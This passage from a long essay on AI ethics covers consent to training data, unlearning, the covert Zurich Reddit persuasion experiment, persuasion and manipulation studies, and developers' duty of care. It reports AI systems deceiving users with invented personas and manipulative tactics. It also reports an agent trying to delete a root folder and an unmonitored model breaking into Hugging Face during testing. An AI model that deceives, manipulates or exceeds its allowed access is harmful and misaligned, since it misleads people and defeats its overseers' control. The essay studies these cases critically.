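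Opt-out systems suit developers because most people never object. These systems respect autonomy only if people know their content is being used and can easily refuse. A common method is a file called robots.txt, which website operators use to ask automated programs not to collect a site's content. The file is not legally binding. It also reflects only the operator's wishes, and an operator may be willing to sell posts that the people who wrote them would rather keep out of a model.

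Opt-in comes closest to informed consent. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, has made agreements with the voice companies Replica Studios and Narrativ that let actors opt in or out and give them some say over how the companies use their voices. Pistilli and Trevelin think it is unclear how well this protects actors, but a union can at least bargain for terms a single actor could not get. Opt-in has serious drawbacks for ordinary web text. Developers could not reach most authors, and if few replied, the resulting models might serve people worse. A reasonable compromise would be opt-in for faces, voices and health information, and an effective opt-out for ordinary public writing.

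### Withdrawal after training

Under the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time. Before training, a developer can delete that person's file. During training, each document slightly changes many of the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, and each parameter comes to reflect a huge number of documents. After training, the model has no separate entry for each person that an engineer could delete. People can therefore give consent in a moment but can't take it back without complete retraining, which Pistilli and Trevelin call the temporality problem.

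Retraining from scratch without the data is the surest remedy, but it is slow and expensive. It may also be incomplete, since other people's documents may repeat the same facts and the new model may learn from text that the old one generated. Retraining doesn't affect copies of the old model that people have already downloaded. Companies that build on another firm's model often can't see the original dataset, so they may not know whose consent they need.

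Machine unlearning is a family of cheaper methods that adjust a finished model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. These methods can make a model much less likely to repeat a passage in normal use, but the passage may still be recoverable. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, a 2025 conference paper, Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to keep the rest of the model useful. The models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. When the researchers stored each parameter less precisely, a routine way to run models on cheaper hardware, the figure rose to 83%, which shows that the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. On this evidence, unlearning may stop a company's own chatbot from reciting somebody's data, but it is not a substitute for deletion.

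Clinical trials have a similar problem. In American drug trials, researchers keep the data they gathered before a subject withdrew, because removing it could bias the results. The problem is milder there because a result such as an average blood pressure can't be used to imitate the subject's voice, as a trained model might be. An honest consent form for training data would state that people can withdraw fully until training begins, and after that only from future models.

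### When a board may waive consent

Some research can't work if people know about it. Under the Common Rule, an ethics review board may waive or alter consent if the study meets all of these conditions:

- The study involves no more than minimal risk.
- Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do the study without it in that form.
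- The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
- Where appropriate, the researchers give subjects the relevant information afterwards.

Whether a board waives consent depends partly on how it reads "minimal risk" and "impracticable". The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Waiver or alteration of informed consent and HIPAA authorization* measures minimal risk against the daily life of the average person, not that of the particular subject, because otherwise researchers could expose people with dangerous lives to more danger. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia counts consent as impracticable if seeking it would make the study impossible or threaten the validity of its results.

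The American Psychological Association's rule on deception, reproduced in Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials*, allows it only if the study has significant prospective value and no honest method is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research that they reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception to participants by the end of data collection and let them withdraw their data.

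### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there.

In a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team says it assigned each post at random to one of three treatments. In the first, language models wrote replies after seeing only the post. In the second, the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, the replies came from a model trained on earlier comments that had won deltas.

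According to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, the team started with 34 accounts, but Reddit hid the posts of 21 of them within two weeks. The moderators counted about 1,700 comments, while The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas.

The models posed as invented people. *META*, by the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed a public archive of 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed some identity in the first person. A language model coded the comments, and the figure includes harmless claims about a job as well as invented traumas. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment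 on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* reports that the planned prompt let the models make up a persona and past experiences.

According to the draft, 18% of the personalized replies won a delta, compared with 17% of those based on the post alone, 9% of those from the specially trained model, and a human baseline of 3%. The profiling, which was the most intrusive part, seems to have added little. The political scientist Kevin Munger objects that the team commented on 1,061 posts but dropped every post that was later deleted, leaving 478. He writes in *do not worry about ethical implications* that this could explain the entire effect if posts with persuasive replies were more likely to survive.

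The university's ethics committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" beforehand and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. This advice was not binding. The researchers told users nothing until the study was over, and they broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI content. The moderators add that the team switched from "values based arguments" to personalized ones without consulting the committee again.

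The Common Rule's conditions are a useful test for this study, although the rule did not govern it. They resemble the checks that the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst describes in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025).

The researchers said that they had reviewed every comment for harm, and the university later called the risks minimal. That seems right for a reply about teachers' pay, since users had asked for counterarguments and people meet liars online every day. But a false counselor is more dangerous than an ordinary liar, because people may act on a professional's advice. Hurst thinks the counselor persona probably meant the study was not low-risk, though he admits that a committee might not have foreseen it. The review was also looser than it sounds, because the team's plan, which Munger quotes, allowed a researcher to check a comment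 "shortly after its publication", when a user might already have read it.

The team's best argument that it had no practicable alternative is that people behave differently when they expect someone to manipulate them, and malicious actors will not warn them. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method is safer, but it can't show whether a live user changes their mind. A better alternative was to let volunteers agree to join a study of online discussion and tell them about the AI afterwards. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* cites two Irish researchers, Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who describe studies that disguise their exact purpose. The setting would have been less natural, but people would have chosen to be in a study.

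The team needed some personal details to test personalization, but volunteers could have supplied their own. Instead, the team falsely stated in its prompt for the profiling model that users had "provided informed consent" and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy.

The forum banned undisclosed AI, so users had reason to think that they were talking to people. Hurst argues that the researchers needed the moderators' permission, just as they would need a school administration's permission to study its pupils. The researchers could have asked the moderators without alerting users. The moderators say that they would have refused, but a likely refusal is a reason to ask and does not make asking impracticable.

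The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025, after it had ended. Users found out on April 26, when the moderators published their post. The moderators caused part of that delay because they were waiting for the university to answer their complaint. Hurst would also have required the researchers to let users keep their data out of the results.

The study therefore fails several conditions, most clearly because of the personas. The researchers' defense still has some force. They said their accounts posted little in a forum with about 7,000 posts a day, and that society needs to know what covert AI can do. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho that the researchers were right about the challenges of AI and probably well-meaning. A version that had the moderators' permission, used no invented biographies or profiling, and was promptly explained to users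 might well have passed.

The moderators asked the university to apologize and help stop publication. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter review, but said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It also told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that the researchers were responsible. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers first defended the study, then apologized fully and decided not to publish.

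Critics also worried about the forum itself. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they aren't arguing with bots. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that guidelines may need to include community consultation, because individual consent does not cover harm to a shared space.

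### Limits on what a volunteer may accept

Even if every user had consented, a board would still have had to decide whether the risks were justified. The Common Rule requires it to find the risks reasonable in relation to the expected benefits before researchers enroll anyone. The Nuremberg judges ruled out experiments likely to kill or disable the subject, except perhaps when doctors experiment on themselves.

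Limiting the risks of a study even when volunteers consent to them can look like paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. Adults may climb dangerous mountains, so it may seem that they should also be allowed to join dangerous studies. One answer is that volunteers remain free to take risks, but the limit restricts which risks a scientist who stands to gain from the results may invite them to take. Volunteers also rely on the researcher's estimate of the danger, and if that estimate is wrong, even a perfect consent form will misinform them. A serious injury to a volunteer can also damage public trust in research, even if the volunteer consented willingly.

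Ethics boards can allow some risk to volunteers. They can approve trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers with a disease, for example, if the expected benefit is large enough and the researchers have kept the danger low.

Some AI studies need the same kind of limit. Suppose researchers want to learn how chatbots make delusions worse, and they recruit people with a history of psychosis to spend a month with a model that agrees with everything they say. Even if the volunteers understand the risk and are eager to help, a board should refuse to approve the study, or insist on a much shorter one with a psychiatrist watching and ready to stop it.

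## Autonomy as protection from manipulation and dependence

Informed consent protects people at the moment they agree to something. Most people who use a chatbot never join a study, but months of conversation may still change what they believe, what they want and what they can do without help. Respect for autonomy therefore has to cover these effects as well as consent.

### Three senses of autonomy

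AI guidelines have extended the medical idea of autonomy to include human control over machines. Porter and colleagues group human control, consent, self-determination, dignity, empowerment and liberty under this principle. The threats they list include software that nudges people into doing things they otherwise would not, misinformation, hiring programs that judge applicants on features they cannot control, and machines that their operators cannot stop.

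This section distinguishes three aspects of autonomy. People decide for themselves when they, and nobody else, make the choice. They have the capacity to decide well when they have roughly accurate information, can reason about it, and know what they care about. They keep control over delegated tasks when they can check, stop or take back what they have handed to a machine.

A system can support one aspect of autonomy and damage another. Suppose a woman suspects that her colleagues are plotting against her and asks a chatbot whether to resign. If it leaves the choice to her but confirms every suspicion, she decides for herself on the basis of false beliefs. Rules about human control would not address this problem, because no machine took the decision away from her. A tutoring program that refuses to give an adult learner the answer may build the learner's ability while overriding a clear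 request. An AI agent that asks for approval before each email keeps its owner in control, but an owner who has clicked "approve" two hundred times that day has probably stopped making real decisions.

### Manipulation and its neighbors

Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation invalidates consent, but they disagree about which kinds of influence are manipulative, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). *Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) distinguishes manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, adds nudging to these categories and offers working definitions.

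- Rational persuasion gives relevant facts and sound reasons, with an open aim, and lets the person think them over. The chatbot could point out, truthfully, that a cheaper plan would keep the user's saved conversations.
- Manipulation gets around a person's ability to reason or weakens it, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The chatbot could tell the user that it will be heartbroken, or invent a discount that ends in ten minutes. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation.
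- Coercion takes options away by force or threat. The chatbot could threaten to send the conversations to the user's family.
- Nudging changes how the options look without removing any. The chatbot could present "pause for a month" as the default and mention "cancel" last.

The border between nudging and manipulation is the hardest to draw. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says 90% of patients survive it than if the surgeon says 10% die. Defenders of nudging reply that the surgeon has to present the odds one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds by comparing this to a crowded subway car, where passengers are bound to bump into each other, but this does not entitle a man to push a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview.

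*The Imbalanced User-AI Relationships as an Ethical Failure of Front-End Design* (Mwadime, 2026) gives the example of medical software that displays a drug recommendation in bold with the prescribing box already ticked, so a doctor who disagrees has to untick it. Whether this is manipulative depends partly on why the designers chose that default. It is easier to defend if they chose it to save doctors time on a routine choice than if they chose it to increase a drug company's sales.

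One influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence, which a person does not notice and could not easily notice. This covers many defaults and most deception, but not nagging or guilt trips, which can work even though they are hard to miss. A chatbot that acts heartbroken would be manipulative even if the user saw exactly what it was doing, so making an influence visible does not always make it acceptable.

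### Experiments on persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the average condition, they moved 9.4 points further toward the model's position than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they initially opposed the position. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

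Personalization added less than half a point to AI's persuasiveness on average, although many people fear that AI will persuade by profiling its targets. It also seems to have added little in the Zurich experiment on Reddit. Telling the models to give plenty of facts and evidence worked better than telling them to use stories or moral appeals, but it also made some models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under these instructions, compared with 78% under others. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to make up facts did not make it significantly more persuasive.

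These results measure how far people's views shifted, but not whether they shifted for good reasons. Somebody who changes their mind after hearing a strong argument is exercising autonomy, but is counted the same way as somebody misled by a false statistic.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a newer study by much of the same team, confirmed the effect and compared AI with skilled people. Its four experiments had 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did paid research in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional canvassers.

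AI's advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was misinforming them. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

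This last result matters most for autonomy. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as succeeding only if the evidence survives the listener's own scrutiny. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims in a typical 15-minute conversation. Hardly anyone can check that many, so a conversation can weaken a person's capacity to decide well even without threats or guilt trips.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they found no lasting effect on donations. The participants were also paid volunteers, and few people would sit through such a debate without pay. But someone who talks to the same assistant every day hears far more from it than any participant did.

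Akbulut and colleagues looked specifically for manipulation in nine experiments, in which 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India made choices about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some first talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and others read one-sided information cards. The researchers gave the model a covert goal in every conversation. In about half, they also told it to use manipulative tactics, and in the rest they told it not to deceive. In the policy conversations, the model used a tactic such as an appeal to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% without that instruction.

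More manipulation did not reliably change more minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, though they may not have caused it. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and results from India differed from those in the other two countries. A developer therefore cannot assume that a result for one topic in one country holds for other topics or countries.

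Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. A manipulative reply wrongs people by bypassing their judgment even if it fails, much as a careless prescription is wrong even if the patient stays well. Their experiments measure how often a model tries to manipulate better than they measure its effects, because the researchers counted every change of mind, whether honest or manipulative arguments had caused it. The researchers also deceived participants with invented charities and supplements, and explained this afterwards. Nobody's savings or health were at stake, because the researchers could not ethically cause real losses.

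### What happens in ordinary use

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what somebody truly values, so they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. That potential is severe, for example, if Claude confirms a delusion or a user hands it decisions in many areas of life.

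Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Claude rarely invented claims outright. More often, users asked it to confirm something they already suspected, then built on its confirmation. Some users sent romantic or family messages that Claude had drafted and quickly regretted it, because the words did not feel like their own.

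The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs up more often than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had apparently acted or judged against their own values, and these users had often expressed regret. People with a distorted picture of reality usually don't know it, so their approval is poor evidence that a chatbot respects their autonomy.

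The study's main weakness is that the researchers saw only single conversations, not the rest of the users' lives. A man who has Claude write all his text messages may be losing the ability to speak for himself, or he may just dislike texting. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging answer. Among the rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine whether this was due to changes in the models, the users or the way people used the models.

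*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 AI assistants on six behaviors: asking clarifying questions, respecting the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries. A language model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and another model scored the assistants' replies. Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for respecting the user's values.

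Models that did well on one test did not always do well on the others. Anthropic's models had the best results overall but the worst on respecting values, a test in which the imaginary user might, for example, care more about palindromes than about money. Scores on maintaining social boundaries, such as declining to be someone's girlfriend or financial adviser, fell from around 90% for Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4 models. These models are now out of date, but the drop suggests that support for autonomy does not always improve as models become more capable.

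Each test consisted of one message and one reply, so it could not detect dependence that grows over months. The scores also rest on a contested idea of agency. In the test on important decisions, an imaginary user asks the assistant to make a choice for them, such as whether to quit a job, and gives reasons why it should. The assistant loses points if it agrees to decide. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that declining protects the user, but declining also ignores the user's explicit request. When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, they often disagreed with each other, and the automated judge was closer to their average than individual raters typically were.

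### What the principle asks of developers

Developers should make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI. People may want to confide only in another person, or may not want to spend an evening arguing with software, and they can't act on those wishes without knowing what they are talking to. This reason doesn't depend on labels protecting people from persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that did not find AI-written messages to be less persuasive when they were labelled as such.

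Disclosure should cover the system's aim as well. If a political campaign has instructed a chatbot to win votes, voters need to know that even more than they need to know that it is an AI. The law may require less. The European Union's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues describe it, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause significant harm or are likely to.

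Developers also should not optimize a product for engagement at the expense of the user's goals. A person who uses a chatbot to learn Spanish wants to eventually stop needing it, but a company that trains the chatbot to maximize minutes of use has an incentive to delay that. People also keep using products that help them, so long use is not bad in itself. A developer can find out whether long use is helping people by asking users at the start what they want and asking weeks later whether they got it.

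A thumbs up at the end of a conversation can't replace those questions. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it flattered users too much. Ordinary safety training doesn't solve the problem either. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. This one was meant to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering replies, choosing the answers the model scored highest neither reduced such replies nor increased them much. Developers who want fewer disempowering replies have to measure them separately.

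People should be able to take back what they delegate. An AI agent should keep a readable record of what it has done, let its user withdraw permissions at any time, and ask before it does anything irreversible, such as sending a message or selling shares. Porter and colleagues note that resuming manual control can be dangerous, as it would be if a passenger grabbed the wheel of a self-driving taxi at speed. In such cases an off switch may be unsafe, and the system needs another way to stop safely.

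People may also have the power to override a system in name only. Mwadime describes a telemedicine service in Africa in which an AI suggests replies and next steps in the chat between clinician and patient. Clinicians can reject a suggestion, but nothing on the screen explains where it came from or what information might be missing. Patients have to choose from fixed prompts, so they can't correct a misreading in their own words. Mwadime recommends a visible override button, an explanation that users can open, an indication of how certain the system is, and space for patients to add context. These changes are inexpensive and would make the override useful in practice.

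### Choosing to rely on a machine

People may also freely decide to let a machine choose for them. Patients do something similar when they tell a trusted doctor to do whatever seems best, and a doctor who forced them to study every option would not be respecting them. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference is not disempowering in itself, and they think the same is true of losing a skill. For example, someone who has GPS can lose the ability to navigate by the stars without losing anything they need to live by their own values.

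This is a good answer to anyone who treats all dependence on AI as a loss of autonomy, but it is weaker when the product helped create the wish to depend on it. One man might let a chatbot plan his dinners because the subject bores him. Another might talk to one for months, stop calling his friends, and start asking it whether to shower or eat first. Nobody forces either of them, but the first could explain why the arrangement suits him and could end it tomorrow, while the second may be unable to do either.

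Reliance is roughly autonomous if people understand what they are handing over, still endorse the arrangement when they think about it away from the product, and could stop without undue hardship. Developers can't check whether every user meets these conditions, but they can avoid making them harder to meet. A chatbot should not disparage a user's friends or therapist as sources of help. It could also let users set limits in advance, such as allowing it to comment on messages to a partner but not write them. If a user later asks it to break such a limit, reminding them of it respects their earlier choice.

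When a user asks whether to quit their job, a chatbot should usually give an honest opinion, explain its reasons, and ask about whatever it doesn't know. Refusing to answer would be paternalistic, while a bare "yes, quit" would encourage the user to stop thinking about a decision they will have to live with.

More caution is appropriate when people give up an ability they need to judge the machine's output. A driver who can't read a map will still notice when GPS has led them to the wrong town, but someone who no longer forms their own opinion of their friends and family has little to check a chatbot's advice about them against.

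## Non-maleficence and the care developers owe

A person who follows a chatbot's bad advice may lose a job or a marriage, even if they chose freely and knew they were talking to software. Non-maleficence covers losses like these. It requires developers to take enough care, but it can't require them to hurt nobody, because almost any product with hundreds of millions of users will hurt some of them. Most of the disagreement is about how much care is enough.

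### What counts as harm

The philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as a setback to someone's interests, the things they have a stake in, such as health, money, privacy and reputation. A diabetic user who falls ill because a chatbot recommended the wrong insulin dose has suffered harm in this sense.

Wronging someone means violating their rights, which is possible without harming them. The Zurich team wronged the Reddit users it secretly profiled, although many of them probably suffered no harm. People can also be harmed when nobody has wronged them, as when a translator loses clients to a better program. Offense is a passing feeling such as disgust or embarrassment. A chatbot that swears at an adult causes offense, but one that tells a depressed teenager that nobody would miss them may do harm. Failing to help leaves people in the situation they were already in. A model that refuses to read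 an X-ray has not injured the patient, though the refusal may be a failure of beneficence.

The border between harming and failing to help is disputed. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, imagine a financial planner who is more cautious than the client. The client's savings are safer, but the client loses a chance at higher returns. They argue that future income matters in the same way as past income, so the client has grounds for complaint. That seems right if the client asked for more risk and relied on getting it. Otherwise the missed gain is closer to a failure to help, and if it counted as harm, every cautious default would too.

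### Causing, risking and enabling

Developers cause harm when their system does the damage. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents. One said the cybersecurity team had flagged an agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that contains everything else on a computer. If an agent like that wiped a customer's files, its developers would have caused the loss. They impose risk by giving the agent the power to delete files, even if it never deletes any.

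Developers enable harm when someone else causes it with their help, as when a criminal uses a model to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The criminal chose to do it and carries most of the blame, just as a shop that sells a kitchen knife is not usually responsible for a stabbing. The shop bears more responsibility if the buyer has said they plan to stab someone, or if the product has hardly any use except crime. A developer's responsibility also depends on how much the help adds to what the criminal could get elsewhere.

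An AI company often has more control than the shop does, because a company that runs the model on its own computers can refuse a request or close an account. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developers' safeguards and how they test them. A developer that publishes its model as a file gives up most of this control, so it has to take its precautions before release.

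### Due care, negligence and recklessness

*Donoghue v Stevenson*, a 1932 British case, did much to shape the legal idea of a duty of care. It concerned a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle that allegedly contained a snail. The court held that people must take reasonable care to avoid injuring their "neighbours", meaning anyone their actions affect so directly that they ought to have that person in mind. Clatterbuck and colleagues start from this case when they ask what developers owe users.

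The American judge Learned Hand offered a formula for reasonable care in 1947. A precaution is due if its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss, or B < P × L. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $5 million and remove a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss. The expected loss is $10 million, so skipping the testing would be careless. The formula is crude, since it puts a price on lives and ignores who bears the loss. It is also hard to apply to AI because P is often little better than a guess.

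Someone who takes an unjustified risk is reckless if they know about it and negligent if they should know but don't. In Clatterbuck and colleagues' example, a driver who knows the brakes are bad is reckless, and one who has never had them checked is negligent.

In the ransomware case, the developer was negligent if it never tested whether its model would write ransomware. It was reckless if its tests showed that the model would, and it released the model with no safeguards. If it tested thoroughly, added filters and watched for abuse, and the criminal got through with a trick that nobody had seen before, it may have taken due care even though a victim lost their files. It would then have to fix the hole promptly, because after the first attack it knows about the risk.

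In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. That looks more like negligence than recklessness. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, commented that with AI "you should expect the unexpected", which is a good reason to monitor a model whose abilities are uncertain.

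Clatterbuck and colleagues also describe the March 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that would probably have prevented the crash, and people working on the car had reportedly warned that it was not ready for the road. Going ahead after such warnings is close to reckless. But investigators named the test driver's distraction by a phone as the probable cause, and prosecutors charged only the driver. The driver had covered the same route more than 70 times, and the car gave a warning only 0.2 seconds before impact. Putting a person in charge doesn't meet a developer's duty of care if that person has no realistic chance to intervene.

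Following common industry practice is not enough either. Lee and colleagues found that the 35 IBM developers they studied dealt with risks to the product and the business before they considered users' privacy or effects on society, and lacked reliable ways to check whether their safeguards worked. The study covered only one company, but if such gaps are common, a developer could match its competitors and still be negligent.

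### Double effect

A company that releases a good coding model to millions of people can be nearly certain that some of them will use it for crime. The doctrine of double effect is an old attempt to explain when people may go ahead although they foresee harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that one may kill an attacker in self-defense if one intends only to save one's own life. In a standard version, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions:

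- The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
- The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
- The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
- The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The usual example is a pilot who bombs a weapons factory knowing that some civilians nearby will die. Defenders of the doctrine think this can be permissible, but that bombing the same number of civilians to break the enemy's morale is not. Plausible versions also require people to keep the foreseen harm as small as they can. The political philosopher Michael Walzer adds that they must accept some risk or give up some benefit to do so.

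The coding model easily meets the first three conditions. Writing software is morally neutral, the company wants honest customers, and their programs do not depend on anyone else's malware. To meet the fourth condition and the duty to minimize harm, the company has to show that the benefits are large enough to justify the harm and that it has made real sacrifices to reduce misuse, such as delaying the release or losing some customers. The doctrine does not excuse every unintended harm, although people often think it does.

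The third condition rules out some releases. A company that sells an app for making fake nude pictures of real people can't call those people's humiliation a side effect, because the pictures are the product. The case is harder when a developer releases a poorly guarded model to learn from real attacks how to defend against them. If it learns only when attacks succeed, it is using the victims' losses as a means to better defenses.

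Intentions are hard to judge from outside. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally if they disapprove of it, so a company's critics and its employees may disagree about whether it intended the harm a release caused. For most misuse, due care is a more useful standard than intention because it is easier to check what the company tested and which precautions it took.

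### How small risks add up

If a flaw in a chatbot's replies seriously hurt one user in 100,000 each week, a company with 800 million weekly users would hurt 8,000 people a week. A doctor who imposed the same risk on 2,000 patients would hurt about one a year and might never notice a pattern. A flaw in a model also affects all its users at once, whereas different doctors make different mistakes. The minimal risk standard in research ethics is based on the risk to each subject, so a product could meet it and still do a great deal of damage in total.

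In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates that allow a similar calculation. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The company did not say there how many users it had. Both the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* and The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* put the number at about 800 million a week:

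800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

A further 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap, so they can't simply be added together.

By this calculation, one company's decisions about how its model should reply affect 1.2 million people in possible danger each week. If the model replied badly to 1% of them, that would be 12,000 people. Nobody outside the company knows the real rate. In OpenAI's tests, its new model behaved as intended in 91% of conversations about self-harm and suicide, but the company had chosen those conversations for their difficulty, so the other 9% should not be applied to all 1.2 million people.

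The sum does not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Mental distress exists in every society, as OpenAI points out, and any group of 800 million people will include many who are suicidal. Some of them may turn to a chatbot because they already feel desperate. To find out whether ChatGPT makes distress worse, researchers would need to compare, for instance, similar people who do and don't use it, or users of two versions.

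The count is also rough. OpenAI compares its method to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the method wrongly flagged one in a thousand users who were in no danger, those errors would come to about 800,000 people, or two-thirds of the total.

OpenAI has duties to these users even if it did nothing to cause their distress. A pharmacist who had no part in a customer's despair still must not sell them a lethal quantity of pills. The company estimates that its recent changes cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, so a large share of the earlier bad replies were avoidable.

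### Medical safeguards and their AI counterparts

Drug developers can't predict every harm either, so they expose only a few people at first. After laboratory and animal tests, a new drug usually goes to a few dozen volunteers, then a few hundred patients, then hundreds or thousands more. In large trials, an independent monitoring board often reviews the results as they come in. The researchers may also set stopping rules in advance, such as ending the trial if deaths among treated patients exceed those in the comparison group by a certain margin.

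| Medicine | AI development | Where the AI version is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Automated tests, and experts who try to make the model misbehave | Testers may miss dangers they have not thought of |
| Trials in phases | Use inside the company, a test on a small share of users, then wider release | Stages can be short, and may measure what users like instead of what happens to them |
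| Independent monitoring board | Company staff who watch for incidents | The staff work for the company that sells the product |
| Stopping rules set in advance | Pausing training or withdrawing a model | The company usually decides after something has gone wrong |

AI companies have been adding safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sealed-off test environments during research, close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarizes the company's plan for safety incidents. Warnings may come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff judge how serious an incident is, contain it, look for the cause and report it to the authorities if the law requires it. The summary does not include a stopping rule, which would set how much harm would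 force the company to withdraw a model.

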